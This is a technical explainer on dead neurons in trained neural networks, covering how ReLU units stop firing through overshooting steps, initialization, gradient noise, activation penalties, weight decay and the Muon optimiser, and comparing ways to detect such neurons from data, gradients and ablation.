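# Dead neurons in trained networks: how they arise, how they are detected, and whether they can be repurposed safely

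## Why do neurons die during training?

A dead neuron is a unit in a neural network whose output is zero, or nearly zero, on every input in some set, such as the network's training data. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum z through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, which reaches the rest of the network through the neuron's output weights. A common activation function, ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which is zero whenever z is negative. A neuron fires on an input if its activation there is not zero, and otherwise it is silent. Current language models are mostly transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons.

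A neuron that fires normally at the start of training can become silent on the whole training set, and ordinary training often cannot bring it back. For neurons with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), a few lines of calculus explain why, but they do not cover every case. Some networks are silent before training begins. A penalty on activations can silence over 30% of a language model's neurons in the first few percent of a training run. Muon, a popular optimiser for language models, can leave neurons with almost no role although their activations never reach exactly zero.

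### The zero-gradient trap

Take one ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and input x. It computes a score z = w·x + b and outputs a = max(0, z). Gradient descent works out how the loss L (the measure of error) changes with each parameter, then moves each parameter the other way by a step proportional to the learning rate η. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · f′(z) · x and ∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂a) · f′(z),

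where f′(z) is the slope of the ReLU: 1 for positive z, 0 for negative z. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, start from the same update for a single unit, and the trouble sits in the factor f′. An example with negative z contributes nothing to the gradient. If z is negative on every training example, the whole gradient is zero and w and b stay where they are. The output weights stay put too, because their gradient contains the activation a as a factor, and a is zero. "Dead" here means dead on the training set. An input from outside it may still give a positive score.

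A neuron can die in one training step. Suppose it has w = 1 and b = 0, and its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so it fires on every positive input. Suppose it trains on the single example x = 1 with target y = 0, under the loss ½(a − y)². The output and error are both 1, and so are the gradients for w and b. With a learning rate of 0.6, the step gives w = 0.4 and b = −0.6. The score is now 0.4x − 0.6, which is positive only when x is above 1.5, so every later example produces a zero gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same step gives w = 0.9 and b = −0.1, and the neuron still fires for every x above 1/9.

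One step takes the score at x = 1 from 1 to 1 − 2η, so any learning rate η above 0.5 overshoots zero and kills this neuron. At η = 0.6, the score falls to −0.2. A linear neuron would overshoot to the same value, but its slope there is still 1, so the next step would push the score back up. The ReLU's slope there is 0, so the next step leaves the score unchanged.

A small learning rate does not fully protect a neuron. Repeating the step at a rate of 0.1 multiplies the score at x = 1 by 0.8 each time, so after ten steps the score is about 0.11 and the neuron fires only for x above roughly 0.81. Training on this example alone never quite kills the neuron, but it leaves the score so close to zero that a single larger step from another example would.

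The size of the error matters as much as the learning rate, since the step is their product. With a target of −1 instead of 0, a rate of 0.3 is enough to kill the neuron. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) reports a link between dying ReLUs and the scale of the target values, and cites earlier work in reinforcement learning in which small reward scales raised the risk. This fits the toy neuron, whose output of 1 was far above its target. When targets are small compared with an untrained network's outputs, training starts by pushing the outputs down, and targets that shift during training can repeat the push. Momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of past gradients, makes the problem slightly worse. The average still carries the downward push for some steps after the gradient has vanished, so the neuron moves further into the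 region where it outputs zero.

Weight decay generally does not revive a dead neuron. It multiplies each parameter by a factor c slightly below 1 at every step, so after t steps a dead neuron that started with weight 0.4 and bias −0.6 has the score cᵗ(0.4x − 0.6) on input x. Because cᵗ is positive, the score never changes sign, and the neuron stays off as its parameters shrink. Many recipes decay the weights but not the biases, and the neuron still stays off because its score drifts towards −0.6. The exception is a neuron with a positive bias and negative weights, which can start firing again if only the weights decay. For example, a neuron with w = −1 and b = 0.3 is silent on inputs between 0.5 and 1, but it fires on all of them once w has shrunk to −0.25.

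All of this assumes that the neuron's inputs stay fixed, which is true in the first layer. In later layers, x is the output of earlier layers that are still training, and they may shift it far enough to switch the neuron on again. For this kind of reason, Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, separate tentative from permanent death, and call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead neurons for the task. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) argues that ReLU nodes rarely stay dead for the whole of training, but its toy model trains on one example at a time, and its node is inactive on one example and active at the next. A ReLU is often inactive on a single example, but inactivity on the entire training set is much rarer and, on the measurements below, much harder to reverse.

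Neurons can fall anywhere on a continuum between healthy and dead. Douglas and Yu trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and found that most layers settled at firing rates below one half. Layers with low firing rates also tended to settle more slowly. Their analysis of a single unit shows why. Close to the solution, most components of the weight error shrink at each step by the factor 1 − η·Pr[z > 0], where η is the learning rate and Pr[z > 0] is the firing rate. At η = 0.01, a neuron that fires on half the examples halves its error in about 140 steps, while one that fires on 5% of them needs about 1,400. At a firing rate of zero the factor is 1, so the weights stop changing. Douglas and Yu conclude that dying is mostly a problem of slow learning and does not depend on the starting weights. That seems right for neurons that still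 fire occasionally, but it is wrong for a class of networks in which the starting weights determine the outcome.

### Networks that are dead before training starts

Training begins from random weights, usually from a distribution symmetric around zero. Fix one non-zero input and leave out the biases. Each first-layer neuron has a score that is as likely to be negative as positive, so it is off with probability ½. The n neurons of the layer have independent weights, so all of them are off with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If that happens, the layer outputs zeros, every later layer outputs zeros as well, and no gradient reaches any weight. If at least one neuron is on, the next layer receives a non-zero input and the same argument starts afresh. A network of width n and depth k therefore stays alive on that input with probability

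(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ.

At width 2 and depth 10 that is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. At width 8 and the same depth it is 0.96.

In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) use a stricter definition, under which a network is dead if it outputs the same constant for every input. They prove that, at fixed width, the probability that a random network is dead at initialization tends to 1 as depth grows. An earlier paper, *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018), computed the probability of a constant output for bias-free networks of width 2 with a single input by tracking the random network layer by layer. It advised designers to keep that probability below 1% or 10%.

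A network that is alive on one input is alive, so the single-input formula is a lower bound on survival for any larger set of inputs. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, put a ceiling on top of it:

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1).

The upper bound on a network's probability of survival accounts for only one way the network can die, which is that all n² weights and n biases in some layer after the first are negative. Inputs to these layers are zero or positive, so such a layer always outputs zero. Without biases, the exponent in the bound becomes −n². The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide for small networks. At width 2 and depth 10 without biases, the probability of survival is between 0.06 and 0.56. Rister and Rubin prove that the true probability approaches the lower bound as the input set shrinks to a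 point. They argue that it also does so as width and depth grow together, under an assumption about the variance of the output, and their simulations converged quickly with depth.

Chen, Hao and He (2021), in *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, also found survival rates near the lower bound. They trained ReLU networks with 10 hidden layers of width 2 on three one-dimensional functions, with 1,000 random starts each. They used He initialisation, the standard scheme that scales random weights to the width of the layer. Only 3.2% to 5.6% of the runs ended as anything other than a flat line. For a two-dimensional function, with width 4 and 20 hidden layers, the figure was 22.9%, compared with 27.5% from the formula. The match somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the formula gives a lower bound on survival at the start of training,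 whereas Chen and colleagues counted survivors at the end. Runs that collapsed during training presumably lowered their figure.

Changing the initial weights helps prevent neuron death. Chen and colleagues redraw the weights of randomly chosen layers before training. With eight redraws, the survival rate rose from 3.2% to 92.1% on one function, but it levelled off near 40% and 22% on the other two one-dimensional functions. Too many redraws make almost all weights positive, so the ReLU network behaves like a linear one. Rister and Rubin flip the signs of some weights according to the training data, which guarantees that at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the training points stays alive in a k-layer network.

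Making layers wider is the simpler fix. Solving the lower bound for n shows that 99% survival on a given input takes a width of 10 at depth 10, and 14 at depth 100. Layers in language models have thousands of neurons. They also have residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, so a silent layer would not cut off the ones above it. In image networks, batch normalisation centres each neuron's scores on zero across a batch, so at the start of training no neuron is off on the entire batch unless its scores are all identical. Networks that are dead from the start are therefore a real hazard for narrow, deep, plain ReLU designs but close to irrelevant for current language models.

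### Noise, penalties and the size of a step

At ordinary widths, neurons die after training begins, often soon after. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tracked inactive neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, counting each of its 3,904 convolutional filters as a neuron. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. They counted a neuron as inactive if its activation stayed below 0.01 in magnitude on the training data, and found that 512 examples were enough to check this. The number of inactive neurons jumped early in training, few of them recovered, and a high learning rate killed a significant share of the network's neurons.

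The title refers to James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about a demon who lets molecules through a door in only one direction. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so the weights of a live neuron jitter. A neuron near the boundary between active and inactive can cross it, and its gradient is then zero, so the jitter stops. Neurons therefore accumulate on the inactive side even if nothing pushes them there on average.

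Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested whether noise alone can kill neurons, using small networks and 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with training on only the noisy part of the batch gradient and training on plain Gaussian noise. The noisy part alone killed about as many neurons as SGD did. Gaussian noise killed far fewer, which they attribute to it also perturbing dead neurons and reviving some of them. This is fairly strong evidence that gradient noise can push neurons into a dead state from which it cannot revive them. The noise-only runs contained no useful learning signal, so a lack of need for those neurons cannot explain their deaths. When the same group added Gaussian noise to only the live neurons of a ResNet, more neurons died.

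As this picture also predicts, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, both of which add noise to each step, increased the share of dead neurons. So did stronger penalties on the weights, whether L2 (on their squares) or L1 (on their absolute values). As noted earlier for weight decay, shrinking w and b together never carries a neuron across the boundary, but it brings the scores of live neurons closer to zero, so a smaller noisy update is then enough to push them across.

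A penalty can also apply to the activations themselves, and its effect on language models is large. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) wanted as many activations as possible to be zero, because a processor can skip the zeros. They trained models with gated feed-forward layers, where each neuron's activation is a gate score passed through a ReLU, times a second score. They added an L1 penalty to the usual loss, equal to a coefficient times the average absolute activation over all neurons, tokens and layers.

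An L1 penalty on activations pulls small activations towards zero as hard as large ones. The gradient from the language task is weak for a neuron that contributes little, so the penalty drives that neuron's activations towards zero. Once the gate score is negative on every token, the neuron's gate weights, second set of input weights and output weights all receive zero gradient, so gradients can no longer revive it.

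In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, a coefficient of 2×10⁻⁵ cut the average number of active neurons per token from 911 to 29. On average across layers, over 30% of neurons died. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if its activation was zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens, so a neuron that fires once in ten million tokens would usually count as dead. The share of dead neurons passed 30% at around step 1,000 of 30,000, and higher coefficients raised it further.

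The penalty barely changed mean accuracy on seven benchmarks, which was 46.2% with it and 46.4% without it. However, it raised the loss on text from 2.255 to 2.297, a little under 2%.

The timing of these deaths suggests delaying the penalty. Cetin and colleagues trained a model for 5,000 steps with no penalty and then raised the coefficient gradually over the next 5,000. Almost no neurons died, although the final coefficient, 3×10⁻⁴, was fifteen times larger. Neurons that have had time to acquire a function seem able to withstand a penalty that would have silenced them at the start. However, the model was less sparse, with 108 neurons active per token instead of 29, and accuracy was 45.9%. Their other remedy, reinitialising dead neurons during training, is a form of revival.

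By the weight-decay argument, such a neuron's weights shrink for the rest of the run but keep their signs. These feed-forward layers have no biases, and the optimiser decays weights at a rate of 0.1 times the learning rate, which starts at 10⁻³ and falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends near zero, a neuron that dies at step 1,000 finishes with weights roughly a quarter of their size at death.

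The way the optimiser applies weight decay also matters. Adam with L2 adds the decay term λw to the loss gradient before rescaling the sum, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), Adam with L2 left 24% of the neurons nearly unused in a language model of 30 million parameters, and AdamW left 0.9%. A neuron counts as nearly unused here if the norm of its output weights is below a tenth of the layer's average, so it may still activate.

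When an L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam's rescaling makes neurons with weak gradients decay fastest. The penalty adds λw to the loss gradient, and Adam rescales the sum. When the loss gradient is large, λw is only a small correction. When the loss gradient is tiny, the sum is almost entirely λw, and Adam magnifies it into a full-sized step towards zero. AdamW avoids this by keeping the decay proportional to the weight. Consistent with this, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues had found that a penalty inside the loss gave a sparser network than AdamW's decay of the same strength.

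Sager and colleagues then tested whether the ratio of gradient to decay is what matters. They used a ReLU network that learns addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the measured layer, about 84 of them nearly unused. They scored how evenly the neurons share the output, from near 0 (one neuron produces all of it) to 1 (all have equal output weights). Ordinary training with Adam and L2 scored 0.61. Rescaling only each neuron's decay term raised the score to 0.99. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed gave 0.57, close to the score for ordinary training.

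The timing was the reverse of that in the L1 models. The score was still 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data, but had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the network generalised. This is consistent with decay being the cause, because loss gradients shrink once the network fits the training data, leaving little but the decay term.

### Neurons that Muon leaves behind

Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once. A transformer passes a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. In a feed-forward layer with m neurons and a residual stream of width n, the input weights form an m × n matrix with one row per neuron. Muon keeps a running average M of this matrix's gradient and factors it by singular value decomposition as M = UΣVᵀ. The matrix Σ lists how strong the gradient is along each of n directions in the residual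 stream. Muon drops Σ and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so the update is equally strong along all n directions.

One might expect this to treat all neurons alike. It equalises directions, though, and a neuron is a row. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, make this precise in a short proposition. Multiplying by Vᵀ only rotates a row, so the update for neuron i is as long as row i of U. Row i of M is that same row of U stretched by Σ and then rotated, so its length is at least σₙ times the length of row i of U, where σₙ is the smallest singular value. Therefore

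length of neuron i's update ≤ (length of row i of M) / σₙ.

If a neuron's gradients have been small for a while and σₙ is not tiny, its update must be small too.

Muon gives small updates to neurons whose gradients are weak and share a direction with those of stronger neurons. For example, if three neurons have averaged gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0), Muon's updates equal those gradients to three decimals, so the third neuron moves a hundred times more slowly than the others. Adam, which rescales each weight separately, would give the third neuron about the same step as the first. If the second neuron's gradient were instead (0, 0.01), its Muon update would still be (0, 1), because no other neuron shares its direction.

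This can only happen when a layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, as feed-forward layers usually do. If the matrix is square or wide and its rows are linearly independent, every row of UVᵀ has length 1.

A neuron with small updates then barely changes, so it keeps contributing little and receiving small gradients. Dewulf and colleagues trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Under Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one with updates of about average size and one with updates near zero. After some early instability, the split hardly changed for the rest of training. They count a neuron as dead when its gradient stays low and its updates stay small, regardless of how often its activation is zero. The proposition explains why Muon preserves an imbalance between neurons, but not how the imbalance arises.

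The direct fix is to divide each row of the update by its size, so every neuron takes a step of the same length. Dewulf and colleagues applied this only to matrices with more rows than columns, and it removed the dead neurons in every setting they tested. At 340 million parameters, validation loss fell from 2.591 to 2.561.

Scaling every row to length 1 also distorts the update. Muon's UVᵀ has n orthonormal columns, so its squared entries sum to n, whereas those of m rows of length 1 would sum to m. The update therefore can't have both orthonormal columns and rows of length 1 when m is larger than n. It can have orthonormal columns and rows of equal length √(n/m), and the optimiser Aurora finds such an update by repeatedly rescaling the rows and recomputing UVᵀ, a few times per step.

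How much the lost neurons cost is less clear than the headline numbers suggest. At 1.1 billion parameters Aurora beat Muon by 9.1 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. At 340 million it was 0.7 points behind on the same test. Plain row rescaling, which also leaves no dead neurons, averaged 55.5% across eight benchmarks at the larger size, slightly below Muon's 56.0%. Aurora averaged 57.2%. Either the dead neurons were not costing much, or the distortion cancelled the gain. Dewulf and colleagues favour the view that both even rows and an accurate UVᵀ matter, and Aurora's average is consistent with it. (How many dead neurons released Muon models contain is a separate count.)

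Sager and colleagues' addition network gives some independent support for treating each neuron separately. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one rescaling factor, the output stayed as concentrated as before. It spread almost evenly only when each neuron had its own factor. Muon was among the seven optimisers that left the output concentrated in a few neurons, but the decay term also entered Muon's gradient in those runs, so they do not isolate the row effect.

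### What changes with smooth activations

Many current language models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU equal to z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), inside gated layers. Others use GELU, a function of similar shape. Neither has a flat region of zero slope, so the exact trap disappears. If the neuron from the one-step example used SiLU in its dead position, w = 0.4 and b = −0.6, then at x = 1 its score would be −0.2, its activation −0.09 and its slope 0.40, so the next step would push the score back up.

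Further out the slope is small, about −0.03 at a score of −5 and −0.0004 at −10. It is also negative, because SiLU has its minimum near −1.28 and rises back towards zero to the left of it. In that region a gradient step that should raise the activation makes the score more negative. The step can still be of normal size, because Adam scales up a tiny but steady gradient as long as it is large compared with ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator (10⁻⁸ in the models of Cetin and colleagues). A ReLU's gradient is exactly zero at negative scores, so Adam has nothing to scale up.

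Neurons die permanently only when their gradient is exactly zero. This is true of the one-step trap, networks that are inactive from initialization, and the locked state that follows an L1 penalty. A gated layer doesn't prevent it if the gate is a ReLU, as the sparse models show. The noise mechanism only partly depends on an exact zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also saw inactive neurons build up with Swish (another name for SiLU) and with Leaky ReLU, which had a slope of 0.05 instead of zero on the negative side. For these functions, they counted a neuron as inactive if its activation was below 0.01, so the neurons were nearly silent on the training data but a gradient could still reach them.

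The optimiser can contribute to neuron death even when the activation function doesn't output zeros, because Adam with L2 and Muon both act on the size of a neuron's gradient, whatever produced it. Dewulf and colleagues found the same two groups of neurons in gated SiLU layers and in layers with a squared ReLU, where the lowest group collapsed early and never recovered.

Gating probably makes the decline steeper. The gradient for the gate weights is multiplied by the second score, and the gradient for the second set of weights is multiplied by the gate's output. When both scores shrink, each reduces the gradient for the other's weights.

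An exact-zero test does not detect any of this. Cetin and colleagues trained a SiLU version of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on average all 5,632 neurons in a layer had non-zero activations for every token. Identifying any that were not useful would require a threshold on activation, gradient or output weight.

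## How can you tell from data that a neuron is dead?

Testing a neuron on data takes five steps: choose some text, run the model on it, record how often and how strongly each neuron fires, apply a threshold, and repeat on other text. The choice at each step can greatly change how many neurons are counted as dead. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a small ReLU language model and looked at its last layer. On average, 42% of the neurons stayed silent through a passage of 512 tokens, but only 4.4% stayed silent through a batch of sixteen passages.

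### Firing counts

A ReLU neuron's output is either zero or positive, so the simplest test needs no threshold. It counts how often each neuron's activation is above zero across a dataset and lists the neurons whose count is zero. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran this test on OPT, a family of open ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, mathematics problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and other sources. The test needs only forward passes, so they could load one layer at a time and use a single GPU.

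If a neuron's activation count is zero, either no input can activate it or it responds to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample, as Voita and colleagues point out. The second explanation is realistic for these models. In the largest one, they found 5,351 neurons that fire almost exclusively on one to five particular tokens, usually variants of one word, and nearly every time those tokens appear. If the word is rare, such a neuron will look dead in any sample that lacks it.

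Zeros on a sample of inputs can't show whether a neuron is inactive on every input or only on the sampled ones. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes each neuron by a row of numbers, one for each sampled input, and labels it dead on that sample if the row sums to zero, so all neurons labeled dead have identical rows.

Some OPT neurons fire only at the first few token positions, whatever the text is about, so a recording that skips the opening tokens would make them look dead. OPT reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so 20 million tokens cut into full-length pieces contain fewer than 10,000 first positions. Conversely, a neuron may count as alive only because it fires on the begin-of-text marker, which carries no text but accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

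A count taken at one point in training also can't show whether a neuron stays inactive. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead only if it then stays inactive during training. Identifying dead neurons by this definition therefore requires several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training.

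### How rare a silent neuron can still be

Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of all tokens, and the sample is N tokens drawn independently. The neuron stays silent on the whole sample with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form of the bound for that case.

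If a neuron never fires in a sample of 20 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is one in 6.7 million tokens. At that rate, it would fire about 150 times in a billion tokens, which is a modest amount of text for a model in wide use.

The bound applies to one neuron picked in advance, but a dead-neuron count covers all of them at once. If 10,000 neurons each fired on average once in 6.7 million tokens, about 500 of them would stay silent through the sample. For the bound to hold for every silent neuron in a model with 500,000 neurons, the 3 in the formula must be replaced with ln(500,000/0.05), or about 16, which weakens the bound to one firing in 1.2 million tokens.

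Correlation between nearby tokens weakens the bound further. A neuron that responds to chess notation may fire fifty times in an article about chess and never in the next thousand articles, so those fifty firings are closer to one independent event than to fifty. Suppose the 20 million tokens come from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the neuron fires in none of them, the upper bound on the share of all such documents that make it fire is 3/20,000, or one in 6,667. If it fires fifty times in each document that does, its rate per token can be as high as 7.5 in a million, or 7,500 firings in a billion tokens. That is fifty times the bound calculated by treating tokens as independent.

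Wild and Anderson's model gives a rough idea of how firings cluster. When a last-layer neuron fired in a 512-token passage, it fired on about 5% of the tokens on average, though the median was 0.6%, or three tokens. The average includes neurons that fire often in every passage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of topic. Still, the number of separate documents is the safer choice for N.

However large N is, the test can wrongly count a neuron as dead if it activates only on a kind of text that the sample leaves out. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that activate mainly for one language, so a count on English text alone could list a Thai-specific neuron as dead. Repeating the test therefore helps most when the new text differs in kind from the original sample.

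### How long to wait during training

During training, a neuron's past firing can help show whether it has recently stopped. Farias and Jozefiak (2024) use a hypothesis test for this in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*. Their null hypothesis is that the neuron still fires at its usual rate, and they reject it once the current silence is longer than almost all the gaps between firings that this rate would produce.

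If examples are independent, a live neuron that fires on a fraction p of them stays silent for T examples in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Suppose we suspect a neuron is dead once this probability falls below 5%. A neuron that usually fires on half the examples then becomes suspect after 5 silent examples, and one that usually fires on 0.1% of them after about 3,000. A fixed window of 1,000 examples is too short for the second neuron, which has a 37% chance of staying silent throughout it while still alive. It is also longer than necessary for the first, whose death would go unnoticed for an extra 995 examples.

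Farias and Jozefiak prove that, at equal total delay, the error rate of a single window can exceed that of neuron-specific windows by any factor. The difference grows as the firing rates move apart and as the penalty for waiting shrinks. In practice, their method stores only each neuron's average gap between firings and assumes that the gaps follow a geometric distribution, which again assumes independence. It also requires a firing history, so a neuron in a finished model that has never fired on any available data has no usual rate to compare with.

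### Average activation and the dormancy score

A firing count treats an activation of 0.0001 and an activation of 50 alike. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure strength instead, in networks that learn by trial and error to play games or control simulated robots. Their score for neuron i is its mean absolute activation on a set of inputs, divided by the average of that quantity over the H neurons in its layer:

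sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| / ( (1/H) Σₖ mean|hₖ| ).

The neuron is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with mean activations 0.001, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.499. Each neuron's score is its mean activation divided by the layer's average, which is 1.0 here, so the scores equal the means. At τ = 0.01, only the first neuron is dormant. Multiplying every activation in the layer by ten would leave the scores unchanged, so one threshold can work for layers of different scale.

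Sokar and colleagues write that the scores sum to 1 within a layer, but the formula makes them average 1 (in the example they sum to 4). This affects anyone who reuses their thresholds. They used τ = 0 to show that dormancy grows during training, and τ = 0.025 or 0.1 to choose which neurons to reset in their game-playing agents. If the scores did sum to 1, an average neuron in a layer of 512 would score about 0.002 and count as dormant at both 0.025 and 0.1.

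Because the score is relative to the layer's average, a neuron can become dormant even if its own behavior doesn't change. If the fourth neuron's mean rises from 2.499 to 2,000, the layer's average rises to about 500, and the second and third neurons' scores fall to 0.001 and 0.002. Both are then dormant at τ = 0.01.

Averaging also hides rare, strong firing. Suppose a neuron in a layer with an average activation of 1.0 fires at 5 once in 10,000 tokens and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 0.0005, so it scores half as much as the dormant neuron in the first example. But when it fires, its activation is five times the layer's average, and it may matter to the model's output on that token. A firing count on 20 million tokens would record about 2,000 firings, so the neuron would not be classified as dead. Mistaking such neurons for dead ones is probably common in language models, where many neurons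 respond to only a few words.

Mean absolute activation can also make a dead neuron look alive. In a plain SiLU layer, a neuron whose score z stays near −1.28 outputs about −0.28 on every input. Its mean absolute activation is well above zero, but it adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream for every token, as a bias would. Recording the activation's variance as well as its mean would reveal this.

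Earlier studies of language-specific neurons counted a neuron as firing only when its activation was positive. This doesn't work well for gated layers, where the activation is the product of a gate value and a second score. When the gate is open and the second score is below zero, the activation can be large and negative.

Sokar and colleagues estimated the scores in their game-playing agents from 64 examples, and found roughly the same percentage of dormant neurons with 32, 256 or 1,024. By the bound above, a ReLU neuron that fires on 4.6% of independent inputs has a 5% chance of staying silent on all 64. The stable percentage suggests that few neurons in those agents fire that rarely, so a small sample was enough. Other networks can need more examples. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's language model, the share of silent neurons fell from 42% to 4.4% as the sample grew.

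To check the measure, Sokar and colleagues pruned every neuron they found dormant during training, and the agents performed as well as before. Researchers disagree about whether dormancy also explains why agents stop learning. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025), for example, tracks dormancy as one of three correlates and makes no causal claim.

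### Gradients and updates

A neuron's activation shows what it contributes now, and its gradient shows whether training can still change it. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Sokar's formula but replaces the activation with the size of the gradient, so a neuron is inactive if its average gradient size is at most τ times the layer's average.

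In a plain ReLU network, a neuron with exactly zero activation also has zero gradient because of the zero-gradient trap. This holds only for the gradient with respect to the score z, which Liu and colleagues use in their proof. Their formula instead uses the gradient with respect to the activation, which can be non-zero for a silent neuron because later layers would still respond if it fired.

The two scores differ in more complicated networks. Leaky ReLU and similar functions let a neuron contribute when its score is negative, so a small activation no longer means that the neuron is off. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, so a value recorded after it depends on the other neurons. When several branches are added together before the activation function, the recorded value mixes their contributions. The last two problems matter less for the feed-forward layers of a standard transformer,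 because a researcher can record the activations before they reach the residual stream or the next normalisation.

Liu and colleagues compared activation scores with gradient scores on a network with residual connections and normalisation that learns to make a simulated dog walk. Activation scores missed neurons with weak gradients and flagged many with strong ones. Pruning the neurons with the weakest gradients during training reduced performance least. None of the 1,000 neurons they tracked with gradient scores below 0.0095 early in training rose above that value later. The pruning result comes from one task and four runs, so it is suggestive at most for language models.

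A neuron's gradient can also be weak because the model already predicts every token in the sample with near certainty, which makes all gradients close to zero, even those of neurons that fire strongly. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by taking the gradient of the network's summed outputs instead of the loss, and calls a neuron silent only if both this gradient and the activation vanish. Late in training, the gradients from different examples also roughly cancel, so their sum can be tiny even for a useful neuron. Averaging the magnitudes of the per-example gradients avoids this but takes more computation.

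Dewulf and colleagues combine an update measure with an activation measure to look for neurons that Muon left behind in finished models. They freeze the weights, feed in text for 1,000 steps and accumulate the running average of the gradient that Muon would use. From it they compute each neuron's row leverage, which is the squared length of the update that Muon would give that neuron. With m neurons and a residual stream of width n, the uniform value is n/m. A neuron is dead on a dataset if it meets both conditions:

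- its leverage is below 1% of the uniform value in both sets of input weights, the gate's and the second score's;
- the root mean square (RMS) of its activation is below 5% of the layer's median.

Leverage is a squared length, so 1% leverage means an update a tenth as long as the uniform one. Dewulf and colleagues chose both thresholds because these values picked out the dead neurons in models the team had trained. In Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, most neurons met both conditions or neither. The exceptions were in later layers, where a noticeable share had low leverage but large activations. Those neurons may have learned stable features and have little left to learn, and a test based on updates alone would have classified them as dead.

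Dewulf and colleagues then repeated the test on four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, and more than 99% of the dead neurons were the same ones each time. This overlap is stronger evidence than matching totals, since two datasets can give the same count with different neurons. They still call the result preliminary, because the models' training data is not public and one cannot tell from a frozen model how its gradients behaved during training.

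Using RMS and the median helps with two of the problems above. Squaring gives rare spikes more weight, so the neuron that fires at 5 once in 10,000 tokens has an RMS of 0.05, a hundred times its mean. The median barely moves when one neuron's activations become very large. But the median fails in a ReLU layer where more than half the neurons never fire, because it is then zero, nothing can fall below 5% of it, and no neuron is counted as dead. Voita and colleagues found layers like that in OPT.

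### Effect on the output

None of these measures gives the neuron's effect on what the model produces. A neuron with a tiny activation can matter if its output weights are large, and a busy one can be useless if they are close to zero. The direct test is ablation. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron N as active on an input x if

‖LLM(x) − LLM without N (x)‖₂ ≥ σ,

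meaning that removing it moves the model's output embedding by at least a set distance σ. "Neuron" there means any row or column of a weight matrix, which covers more than the hidden units of feed-forward layers.

Testing neurons by removing them one at a time takes a lot of compute. Rnj-1 has 524,288 feed-forward neurons, so the test requires over half a million runs of the model for each input. Practical versions use approximations that process many neurons in parallel. A measure that takes less compute is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, which is its activation times the length of its output weight vector. This measure accounts for the output weights but not for how later layers use the result.

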